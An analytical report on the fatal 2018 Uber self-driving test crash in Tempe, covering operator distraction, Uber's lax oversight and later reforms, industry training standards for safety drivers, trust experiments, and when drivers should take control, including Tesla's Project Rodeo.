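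Landsberg argued that management had become complacent too, deciding that it did not need a dedicated observer because everything was going so well and tagging had become easier. Uber did not list the car's good performance among its reasons. But if Landsberg is right, the company relaxed supervision because the software had improved, which is a mistake according to Koopman and Osyk's argument. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog (2019).

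### What supervisors checked

Uber rarely reviewed footage from the cameras that faced its operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 its reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

Under the disciplinary scheme, all 18 operators should have lost their jobs. But the phone policy allowed for discipline "up to and including termination", so managers could argue that retraining was within the rules. The NTSB did not explain how Uber chose between dismissal and retraining. Any operator who knew a colleague had kept their job after using a phone had reason to doubt that the penalty was automatic.

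The 18 cases show that managers knew some operators were using phones despite the rule. They can't be used to estimate how common phone use was, because Uber made few checks and most of them followed a report. The 18 operators also may not all have worked in Tempe. About halfway through the same period, Uber removed the second person from the car.

That decision also weakened enforcement. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues, but colleagues could report little about an operator who drove alone. No one ever reported the operator involved in the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had examined any footage of her before the crash, and her supervisor did not mention having watched any.

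Uber gave the operator in the Tempe crash an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, when she began driving alone. It judged operators on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, all of which a supervisor could score without knowing where the operator looked while the car was moving.

Uber was also lax about following its written drug-testing policy, which made operators subject to tests before starting work, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. This operator never took one, and her supervisor, who arrived soon after the crash, did not ask her to. The police officer who examined her found no grounds for a test, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, so the missing tests did not contribute to the crash.

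Nobody in Uber's self-driving division worked solely on assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Uber had a technical team for system safety, but it gave the duties of a safety manager to the head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management and was also running the operation whose risks needed assessing. The division had no formal safety plan, only Uber's company-wide "norms", which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

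### Where the operator was looking

On 18 March 2018, the operator was on her second lap of the test route when a woman pushing a bicycle began to walk across North Mill Avenue, away from any crossing. The automated driving system detected her but never classified her as a pedestrian, and at 9.58 p.m. the car struck and killed her at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

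Investigators used footage from inside the car to analyse the operator's gaze during her 39 minutes on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest continuous look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same part of North Mill Avenue. At the 45 mph limit there, a car travels a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

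In roughly the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

The camera footage did not show what she was looking at, but about 15 minutes before the drive it showed her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the bottom of the console, out of view. Police obtained streaming records showing that her account played a television programme continuously from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. She did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes, so she was not tagging.

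Shortly before that, an alert had sounded because the ADS was about to hand back control. She took the wheel three seconds later, tagged the event and soon switched the ADS on again. So even on this drive she could respond quickly to a warning, but she did not watch for errors that came without one.

The operator's behaviour fits complacency better than the vigilance decrement or passive fatigue. She put the phone in place before setting off, so her attention did not simply drift during the drive. She looked back at the road every few seconds, as someone might if they believed quick checks were enough. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had about seven hours available for sleep the night before and had been driving for only 45 minutes.

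The NTSB called the operator's 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction, and also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, since a person can choose to watch a programme because months of uneventful driving have convinced her that it is safe. But the gaze analysis covers only one drive. Footage from earlier shifts might have shown whether she watched the road carefully at first and gradually relaxed, which would be good evidence of complacency, or used her phone from the start, which would suggest that she had never taken the rule seriously.

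### How far the job explains the lapse

The NTSB listed the operator's distraction first in its statement of probable cause. It then listed Uber's failings in risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Finally, it cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

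ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, interpreted the same findings differently. It reported Uber's safety culture as the major culprit and quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that "safety starts at the top". Green would also put the company's failings first. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, so the order of its findings is not necessarily a ranking of responsibility.

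The operator broke Uber's instructions, which required her to watch the road and banned phone use. The case against the company is that it did little to help operators comply. They spent hours alone supervising a car that seldom crashed, and Uber rarely checked whether they were watching the road.

A fatigue policy or a shorter shift would probably not have prevented the crash, because the operator was rested and had not been driving for long. Requiring a separate signature on a rule she already knew would probably not have helped either. A second person in the car probably would have helped, either by seeing the pedestrian or by making her embarrassed to stream a programme, though a colleague can also become complacent or decide to say nothing.

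An automatic alert might have done even more. The system Uber installed after the crash sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver has looked away for several seconds. It would almost certainly have reacted to the 26.5-second look, more than 20 minutes before the collision, leaving time for the operator to put the phone away or for a supervisor to call her in.

It is harder to show that the job made the operator look away. Uber employed 253 other operators in Tempe under the same arrangements, and nobody has published an analysis of where they looked. If nearly all of them watched the road, the crash would mainly reflect one person's conduct, but if many of them also watched programmes, the job would be the better explanation. Uber's own cameras had been recording the evidence needed to decide between these explanations. Without that evidence, the NTSB was right to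 say only that Uber's safety culture "created conditions" that contributed to the operator's extended distraction.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It laid off hundreds of safety drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), and replaced their job with a new one called mission specialist. It also carried out an internal audit and commissioned an outside review led by the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman.

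The internal auditors recommended that Uber research new ways to keep operators alert and revise its performance measures to promote attentiveness. The outside reviewers recommended periodic, unannounced checks on operators. They also told managers to make sure every position in the division had a complete, up-to-date job description.

When Uber returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, it had changed most parts of the job.

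| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Who tags errors | The driver | The person in the passenger seat, who also watches the road |
| Most driving allowed in a shift | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Longest stint before a compulsory break | 4.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Main check on attention | Occasional review of footage | Automatic chime and report to a supervisor |
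| Phone and disciplinary policies | Part of a larger booklet | Separate documents that each specialist signs |
| Responsibility for operational safety | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

Mission specialists had to complete at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before driving a test vehicle on public roads. The new course covered distracted driving, fatigue and how the two people in the car should communicate. Uber required specialists to recertify every year and introduced a fatigue policy and medical examinations. It also gave the NTSB documents showing that it now carried out its drug tests.

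Uber now limited its tests to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, with no passengers and a top speed of 25 mph. The lower speed made a serious injury less likely, but the loop was more repetitive than the one in Tempe, as a driver could complete up to 100 laps in four hours at 25 mph. Uber therefore relied more than before on the breaks, the second person and the gaze alerts to keep drivers attentive.

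The alerts were the biggest change in enforcement, because supervisors could now review footage without waiting for someone to report a violation. When a report arrived, the supervisor watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system as a coaching tool. Drivers may resent the camera less as a result, but how well coaching works depends on what supervisors do about people who keep looking away. The NTSB concluded only that the alerts and the second operator began to address the deficiencies in oversight, and it published no figures on how often the chime sounded or what happened afterwards.

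Before the crash, Uber's operational safety and training teams were part of the operations department, so the head of operations would have had to object to his or her own programme to raise a safety concern. After the crash, Uber moved both teams into a new safety department, under a manager with an extensive background in safety. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

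The slowest reform was the safety management system, which sets safety policy, assesses risks, checks that precautions work and trains staff across the whole organisation. Uber hired someone who had introduced one at a previous employer to lead the work. In May 2019 Uber told the NTSB that the system was at an early stage and could take four or five years to complete. The outside reviewers had expected slow progress. According to the Los Angeles Times, they quoted James Reason, a British expert on human error, who wrote that a safety culture does not spring up ready-made after an organisation's near-death experience.

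The NTSB recommended that Uber finish the work. In August 2020 the company updated the voluntary safety assessment it files with the federal road safety regulator and promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

Uber was one of dozens of companies testing self-driving cars in the United States. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony to a Senate committee, Sumwalt (2019) acknowledged Uber's improvements but said the NTSB remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests.

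## What companies tell and teach their safety drivers

Uber's self-driving division also helped to write training guidance for the rest of the industry, which the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium issued in November 2019. The consortium thanked Uber, Daimler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota for their contributions. According to the consortium, a safety driver's only responsibility is to keep the vehicle safe while the automated driving system is driving, by anticipating failures and taking control if one happens. Nothing in the guidance allows the driver to look away from the road, even on an easy stretch or after a long run without trouble.

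### The consortium's recommended course

The consortium wants companies to choose people who have held a driving licence for at least three years and have had no serious traffic violations in the past three years. Applicants also have to pass a basic driving test, a drug test and a criminal record check. Uber's standard on drink-driving before the Tempe crash was stricter than this minimum, because it covered the previous seven years.

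The consortium asks for more than Uber did on temperament. It says companies should use interviews and questionnaires to find applicants who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it, and who expect it to fail during testing. An interviewer can learn this way what an applicant believes about software. The consortium does not recommend a test of sustained attention, which a company would need to learn whether the applicant will still be watching in the second hour of an uneventful drive.

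Training starts with ordinary driving. Trainees learn traffic law, stopping distances and evasive manoeuvres in a classroom and on a closed course, then practise driving manually in and around the kind of area where the company will test. Defensive driving lessons teach them techniques for staying alert and for noticing when their own attention has slipped, but the consortium does not describe them. Trainees must pass a written exam and a practical test with an experienced instructor before they move on to the automation.

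Trainees then return to the classroom to study the system. Instructors explain what each type of sensor does well and badly, so that trainees can adjust how far they trust the car as conditions change. They also teach trainees to tell whether the automation is on, since a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering itself will not steer.

Back on the closed course, trainees first ride through scripted encounters with actors to learn how the car normally behaves. Instructors then use fault injection, in which they create situations the system cannot handle or run it in a degraded state, and the trainee has to intervene. Companies may use simulators for the most dangerous exercises, but the consortium does not accept them as a replacement for practice in a real vehicle.

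Fault injection is probably the most useful part of the training for silent failures, because the car does the wrong thing and trainees have to correct it themselves. But people on a closed course know that faults are coming, while a safety driver on a public road may wait weeks for one. The consortium partly addresses this by recommending frequent exercises at random moments, which test trainees' responses and make them more aware of where their attention is.

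Before going on public roads, trainees have to pass another written test and an assessment on the closed course. The consortium leaves the content of both tests to the company and sets no pass mark or minimum number of training hours. A company could therefore follow the guidance as written whether it trained its drivers for a week or for two months.

The last stage is supervised driving on public roads. Trainees may begin by riding along or working as the co-driver, and experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex traffic. The consortium rules out fault injection at this stage because it would endanger the public, so the company cannot test how the driver responds to an unannounced failure under real conditions.

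After they qualify, drivers still take written tests on the current hardware and software, and refresher courses on skills they rarely use on the road, such as evasive manoeuvres and responding to injected faults. The refreshers are a sensible answer to Bainbridge's point that operators lose the skills they need most in an emergency. Drivers who break a rule, perform badly or spend a long time away from testing may have to repeat some or all of the training. The consortium does not specify how often to hold refreshers, but recommends that companies review the whole curriculum at least once a year.

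### Rules for the drive

The consortium prohibits drivers from using personal electronic devices while the vehicle is moving. Co-drivers may not use theirs while the ADS is driving, but they may operate the test equipment. The consortium also bans eating, smoking, vaping, headphones and earbuds, and tells companies to limit noise from the radio.

The consortium also wants conversation limited to the safe operation of the vehicle. This rule may make passive fatigue worse, because two people who may talk only about the road are likely to run out of things to say on a loop they have driven many times, and their silence could leave both of them drowsier than unrelated conversation would. The rule would still allow much the same conversation as Cockram and colleagues' participants had with the voice agent, which asked about their surroundings and made them feel more alert.

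The consortium warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer periods as the technology matures and failures become rarer, and that "repeated success during test does not reduce the need for oversight vigilance". Koopman and Osyk similarly argue that better software can be harder to supervise.

But companies can learn more from the warning about the problem than about how to teach drivers to cope with it. Apart from the exercises in noticing one's own attention, the consortium relies mainly on breaks and driver monitoring, which are managers' responsibility. This is probably the right approach, since Mackworth's participants missed signals even though they knew that watching for them was the whole task.

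### American and British standards

SAE International, which publishes the levels of automation, incorporated the consortium's guidance into its standard J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. J3018 applies to Level 3 prototypes as well as Levels 4 and 5. When SAE added the consortium's material, it also changed J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. The December 2020 edition is still current, and the 13-page document costs $112.

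In a 2024 blog post, *SAE J3018 for operational safety*, Philip Koopman wrote that any company testing on public roads should follow J3018. He listed its subjects, which include classroom, simulator, track and road training, workload, route selection and driver monitoring. But he thought it should cover a little more about measuring whether the driver actually reduces the risk. It seemed to him to be based on the assumption that training would make testing acceptably safe, and he recommended that companies also monitor how effective their drivers are.

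SAE International's description of J3018's scope supports this criticism. SAE states that J3018 does not address collecting and retaining data on drivers' performance, and cites legal and risk management considerations that companies should bear in mind. Those considerations may partly explain the omission, since stored footage of a driver looking at a phone could help a safety manager but could also be used in a lawsuit against the company. A company could therefore follow J3018 without keeping the records that would show whether its training works.

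The British Standards Institution (BSI) published its equivalent, PAS 1884, in November 2021 and offers it free. *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide* (2021) is for any organisation that trains or uses safety drivers in trials. It also covers people who supervise a vehicle from outside, as long as they can see it, and applies to trials on private land as well as public roads.

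BSI's list of training topics resembles the consortium's but is more specific to the individual trial. Drivers learn the route, its hazards and what the organisation has done about them, as well as how the vehicle should behave and how it may behave unexpectedly. They also learn the "abort criteria", the conditions for stopping a test. These could help a driver who is unsure whether a problem is serious enough to stop, because the organisation has already made part of the decision.

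Unlike J3018, PAS 1884 covers performance records as well as training records. It also covers monitoring of safety drivers by the organisation that runs the trial. But BSI does not endorse particular courses and did not intend the guide as a certification system. A company that says it follows PAS 1884 is therefore describing its own procedures, and readers have to trust that description unless someone has checked them.

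*Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (BSI, 2026), or PAS 1881, is a stricter companion to PAS 1884 for organisations that write safety cases. It is a specification rather than a guide, and BSI published a new edition in March 2026. In its description of PAS 1881, BSI writes that safety drivers should be able to intervene appropriately, including in emergencies, so that a trial can rely on them "as a safety mitigation". This is a higher standard than completing a course. To show convincingly that its drivers meet it, an organisation would need evidence of how they behave when the system fails.

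SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, issued on 20 July 2026, introduced certification for individual drivers. A driver takes a skills examination with an SAE-certified examiner and receives an endorsement added to a more general test-driver certificate. An independent administrator keeps the register, and test facilities can use the endorsement to find qualified drivers.

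An outside examiner is better than a company marking its own tests, particularly if the company needs drivers quickly. The endorsement may also make it easier for drivers to transfer their qualifications between employers. But while the examiner can establish that candidates are able to control a failing vehicle, the examiner can learn little about whether they will watch the road on a routine shift several months later, because candidates know they are being watched during the test.

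### From the guidance to a company's own course

Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019) reports that all members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium were to support the 2019 guidance in their safety operations. The consortium announced in February 2023 that Waymo and Uber had joined, which is some evidence that Waymo accepts the guidance. But the consortium expects developers to adapt their programmes to their own vehicles and operating areas, so membership does not show how long Waymo's course lasts or how its instructors describe the software.

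Audits are better evidence. In 2021 the certification body TÜV SÜD audited the self-driving developer Argo AI to verify its procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers, according to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. An auditor can check that a company has written the procedures and follows them, but showing that drivers then keep their eyes on the road would require footage from their shifts.

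The instructions whose wording is known, from Google's commuter trial and from Uber, are strict. Neither company told people they could look away because the car was driving well, although Uber's operators had to glance at a tablet for tagging. The accounts that Chu and colleagues collected in China do not suggest that employers there told drivers to relax, either.

A supervisor can contradict the training course in a few words, for example by telling a nervous new driver that the car can handle a certain junction. An outsider judging a current operator such as Waymo, Tesla, Zoox or Aurora would therefore need drivers' accounts of what supervisors told them as well as the course material. Knowing how many trainees failed would also help. Job advertisements are a poor substitute because they describe the work to people who have not yet taken the course.

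### Drivers who looked at the hazard and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers act on strictly worded instructions, using 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. The researchers and participants all worked for Volvo Cars, but no participant was a test driver or had a job that involved developing automated driving.

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car, mostly at 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After about half an hour, there was an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. It was visible in a bend when the Volvo was about 14 seconds away, but the car in front then hid it. That car swerved when the Volvo was about three seconds from the object, revealing it again.

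In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car was "designed to be capable of driving itself during the whole drive" but that they should supervise it anyway. Nobody reminded them to watch the road. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Nobody hit anything because the car braked by itself, but only one person had begun to steer before the car braked.

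For the later experiments, the researchers gave fuller instructions and had the car warn people when they looked away. They also switched off the car's automatic response to the object, so a participant who did nothing would hit it.

| Instruction | Reminders | Participants | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement that the car could drive itself but needed supervision | None | 30 | Car braked by itself |
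| Two-page manual on the driver's responsibility and the car's limits | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 |
| Half-hour lesson with videos of situations the car could not handle | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 |
| The same half-hour lesson | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The reminders worked as designed, and nobody in the group with the manual looked away for longer than eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 people (28%) in the later experiments hit the object, even though all of them had looked towards it. Seven of the nine who crashed in the last group also had their hands on the wheel shortly before the collision.

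Most of the people who crashed had expected the car to deal with the problem. They rated their trust in it at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the object. Several explained that the car had driven faultlessly until then. They gave these ratings after the event, which may have affected their answers, but one would normally expect a collision to lower trust. According to Victor and colleagues, a driver has to understand the need to act as well as look at the hazard.

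In their half-hour lesson, participants learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer round them. Some had heard this only the day before, others up to two weeks earlier. Eleven of the 16 people who crashed after the lesson said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One participant's remark that "it might handle this" suggests that they may well have remembered the rule and still waited to see whether the car would respond.

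Attention still mattered. Among people who had taken the lesson, six of the 16 who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the object. So the experiment is a poor argument against monitoring where drivers look, but it suggests that drivers could respond too late even if a company's cameras never recorded them looking away.

Instruction may still have prevented some collisions. Victor and colleagues could not calculate how many, because they had no group that received minimal instruction and then had to avoid the object without help from the car. Most people who received instructions did avoid it. A slightly smaller share crashed after the lesson (27%) than after the manual (31%), but with only 16 people in the manual group, that difference could easily be chance.

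The most useful lesson for a training course is that trainees should practise overruling the car as well as learn its limitations. The consortium's fault-injection exercises provide this practice, whereas Victor and colleagues showed their participants videos. Practice with one kind of fault may not be enough, though. For the 16 people who received the manual, the car drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did not correct it, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 failed to avoid the bag. Those five either regained their trust quickly or did not connect a steering error with a failure to see an obstacle. The experiment did not include a debrief, in which an instructor could have explained the connection.

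The 28% of participants who hit the obstacle can't be used as an estimate for safety drivers, because the participants were not professionals and had supervised the car for only half an hour. A backup safety driver rode with them, and some participants said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous in a controlled test. A professional on a public road has more to lose from waiting and, after a good course, has corrected the car many times. But they may also have watched it avoid thousands of obstacles, which makes it more tempting to wait. Nobody can tell from this experiment which influence is stronger.

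### How an introduction changes trust

Instructors also influence drivers by how they describe the car. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people introductory information designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car. They then took a 17-minute simulated highway drive with a side task. They had to take over in one situation to avoid a collision, and taking over was optional in two others.

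People whose introduction had raised their trust spent less time looking at the road or the instruments and more time on the side task. They took over 1.15 seconds later on average when they had to, and all six people who hit the obstacle were in this group. At 45 mph, the speed limit where the Tempe crash happened, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.15 seconds.

Puzzlingly, the people given the trust-raising introduction also had higher odds of overruling the car in the two situations where doing so was optional, by factors of 3.65 and 5. Greater trust evidently did not make people more passive in every respect, but this group clearly did worse in the situation where a takeover was necessary.

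This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they tell new safety drivers. A company that recruits people by praising its software, then teaches them to expect it to fail, gives them conflicting messages. The short instruction in the first Volvo experiment had the same problem, because participants heard that the car could drive itself the whole way before being told to supervise it. A course could instead open with recordings of the software's recent mistakes, including some that an earlier driver almost failed to notice.

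Körber and colleagues' participants were less like safety drivers than those in the Volvo experiments were. The researchers gave them a side task, as Level 3 allows, whereas a safety driver has to watch throughout. An introduction that raises trust might therefore affect safety drivers less, or it might affect how quickly they act more than where they look.

A 17-minute drive also doesn't show how long the effect of an introduction lasts. Victor and colleagues suggest that the trust people gain from using reliable automation may override what they learned in training. If so, a sceptical introduction would protect a new driver at first, but its effect would fade as the uneventful hours accumulated. The consortium's daily briefing on known limitations could help by renewing the introduction before each shift. But a crew that hears the same list every morning may soon stop listening, so managers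 would do better to include something that went wrong the previous day.

Companies could measure how quickly training wears off by injecting faults during refresher courses. They would give the same unannounced faults to drivers who qualified a month ago and drivers who qualified a year ago, then compare how many faults each group missed and how late they responded. Both groups would probably do better than on the road, because people on a closed course expect trouble. If the drivers who qualified a year ago still missed more, the company would have good reason to hold refreshers more often.

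## When safety drivers are told to take control

Trainees also need to learn how early to overrule the car. If the car is closing on a cyclist without slowing down, a driver who brakes at once has plenty of room to stop, but the engineers never find out whether the software would have braked a second later. The takeover may also add a disengagement to the company's record, even if the software would have braked in time. Waiting gives the engineers a fuller recording but leaves less room to stop if the software does nothing.

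A company may therefore want its drivers to wait before taking control but stay alert. Waiting takes closer attention than intervening early, because the driver has to watch the cyclist, look for signs that the car is responding and keep judging how much room is left. The danger is that the driver will misjudge the last safe moment to intervene. If an instruction let attention lapse, for example by telling drivers that the car can handle a certain road alone, the danger would instead be that the driver might not notice the cyclist at all.

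Habitually waiting to take control could still affect drivers' attention over time. Drivers who always step in early never learn what the car would have done, while those who wait and repeatedly see it recover have reason to expect it to recover again. The Volvo employees who hit the obstacle on the test track explained themselves in roughly this way. But waiting also lets drivers see the software's failures more fully, which should make them warier. Waiting is probably most likely to encourage complacency late in development, when the software recovers more often.

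### Uber's two thresholds

The NTSB gave two accounts of when Uber expected operators to take control. In the operations factual report, it wrote that the operator had to be ready to do so "for any reason", such as the car running a red light, encroaching into another lane, leaving the intended route or making any other unsafe manoeuvre. But in a footnote to the final report, it wrote that Uber expected operators to intervene only when circumstances were "truly collision-imminent", and not because of a system error or a misclassified object.

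If the car drifted across a lane line with nothing nearby, an operator following the rule in the factual report would take the wheel, while one following the rule in the footnote would only tag the error.

The two descriptions may be compatible. The footnote belongs to a passage on emergency braking, so the NTSB may have meant it to cover only emergencies. The tablet's icon for takeovers in non-hazardous situations also suggests the broader rule, since Uber would have had little use for it if it wanted operators to intervene only before an imminent collision. Without the instructors' own words, though, it is hard to know which rule an operator would have remembered on the road.

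The footnote's rule would also have been difficult to apply. According to the NTSB, the tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so operators probably could not see how the software had classified an object, such as whether it had labelled a pedestrian a vehicle. In Tempe, misclassification was part of the reason a collision became imminent, so an operator who disregarded system errors until there was a threat of collision would have disregarded one of its causes.

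Neither rule permitted the operator in Tempe to look at her phone, and the threshold for taking control cannot explain why she did. It matters for judging what an attentive operator would have done in her place.

### One second without braking

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", its label for an unknown object. After each change, it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it sometimes predicted that she would stay still and sometimes that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer round her. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to steer round her.

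Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or by increasing the braking faster than a set limit. When the ADS detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, or the operator took control.

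Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had often run into the back of Uber's test cars, although the NTSB did not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

The operator was the main safeguard during the one-second suppression, but the ADS gave no alert when the suppression began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the ADS braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake that hard merely to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

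Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. It had only 1.2 seconds. Even if the ADS had begun braking at once, it could not have prevented the collision within its limits, though it would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

This design fitted badly with the threshold in the footnote, because the software and the operator were each supposed to give the other time to act. The software left the first second of an emergency to the operator, who was supposed to leave the car alone until a collision was imminent. Unless Uber had explained the suppression during training, an attentive operator who heard no alarm might have assumed that the car was about to respond.

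Volvo later simulated how its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded. It assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. With no action by the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and also found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

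After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the suppression period and then removed it. It also let braking increase four times as fast as before and programmed the ADS to brake in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the original concern may still have been justified at 45 mph.

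### How long a driver could have waited in Tempe

An attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian as soon as the radar detected her. The car was then about 350 feet away and nearing the end of a curve, where drivers tend not to scan beyond their own lane. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the point of collision. The pedestrian had just entered the lane to the left of the car's, well within the area drivers normally scan on a straight road.

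The NTSB calculated that a driver who started braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped before reaching her. The NTSB assumed a speed of 44 mph and braking of 0.92 g, which police had found possible on that road surface, and calculated a stopping time of 2.1 seconds.

A simple calculation, which is not the NTSB's, produces a longer window. It assumes that the car stays at 44 mph until the driver brakes and then slows at a constant rate. In feet and seconds, the speed is 64.5 feet per second and the deceleration is 29.6 feet per second squared:

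**stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet**

Subtracting 70 feet from 243 leaves 173 feet, which the car covers in about 2.7 seconds, or 2.6 seconds at the 44.8 mph it recorded as it left the curve.

The NTSB did not show how it arrived at 1.9 seconds. Subtracting its stopping time from the 3.9 seconds before impact gives 1.8, which is close. Doing the same from the moment of detection gives 3.5 seconds, exactly the NTSB's figure for that longer window. If this was its method, it did not account for a braking car covering only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. A driver who braked at 1.9 seconds would have stopped about 50 feet short of the pedestrian. But this calculation leaves out the moment real brakes take to reach full force, so the last safe moment was probably between 1.9 and 2.7 seconds after the car left the curve.

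The table shows how quickly the margin disappears, using the same simple calculation.

| Seconds from leaving the curve to braking | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time | Result of braking at 0.92 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 feet | 0.27 g | Stops 173 feet short |
| 1 | 178 feet | 0.36 g | Stops 108 feet short |
| 2 | 114 feet | 0.57 g | Stops 44 feet short |
| 2.7 | 70 feet | 0.92 g | Barely stops in time |
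| 3 | 49 feet | More than the car can manage | Hits her at 24 mph |
| 3.5 | 17 feet | More than the car can manage | Hits her at 38 mph |

The car travels about 65 feet during each second the driver waits. The first two seconds use up only spare stopping distance, but by the end of the third, the car can no longer stop in time. It is hard to learn from experience how long to wait, because a driver who has often waited two seconds without harm has seen no sign that three would be too long.

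The driver has to notice the pedestrian, decide to act and move a foot to the brake within the 2.7-second window, so only part of it can be spent waiting. Hovering over the pedal shortens only the foot movement. The 1.15-second delay that Körber and colleagues found among people given a trust-raising introduction would take up more than two-fifths of the window.

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the car began to slow down for a planned right turn at the next junction. A driver who was waiting for the car to respond might have thought it was slowing for the pedestrian. By then, the driver had about a third of a second left to begin full braking.

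Whether the driver could have prevented the crash therefore depends on what "collision-imminent" means. If it means when the software recognised an emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian and needed about 68 feet to stop, so no human driver could have reacted quickly enough. If it means when a person would become seriously worried about a pedestrian walking towards the car's lane, that was perhaps two seconds earlier, and the crash was probably avoidable. A company that tells drivers to wait until a collision is imminent needs to specify how many seconds or feet that leaves them.

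### Tesla's Project Rodeo

Tesla test drivers have described a rule that resembles the stricter version of Uber's. In October 2024 Business Insider reported on Project Rodeo, a group of drivers who tested Tesla's driving software on public roads. It interviewed nine test drivers, according to Electrek. Drivers on the project's "critical intervention" team said Tesla trained them to wait as long as possible before taking over. Tesla engineers explained that they get more data if the car keeps driving itself.

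Other accounts of the same article describe the threshold slightly differently. According to Telematics Wire's *Tesla's Project Rodeo Uses High-Risk Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024), the drivers let the software continue after a mistake and intervene at the very last minute. According to The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, they intervene only to prevent a collision. These differences could affect whether a driver intervenes in time. In the Tempe example, "as long as possible" would mean 2.7 seconds if the driver could judge it perfectly. A driver who intervened only when a collision was otherwise certain might already be too late to stop.

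The reports are good evidence that some drivers understood their training this way. They are weaker evidence of what Tesla actually told them, because a trainer may have added conditions that the drivers forgot or left out. Nine drivers are also too few to show how common the practice was. According to Telematics Wire, several drivers said they felt under pressure, which suggests that at least some would have preferred to take over sooner.

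The complaint against Project Rodeo is that Tesla reduced the safety margin to collect data. Other road users bore part of the risk without having agreed to it. None of this amounts to telling drivers to stop paying attention, and the title of The Drive's article refers to stress, not boredom.

Waiting to take control is easier to justify when the car is only being awkward. If it hesitates at an empty junction, the driver can wait to see what it does next, and the engineers learn something at little risk. Waiting is much harder to justify when a pedestrian is in the road, because the driver cannot recover the distance the car travels in the meantime, and the engineers can learn in other ways what the software would have done.

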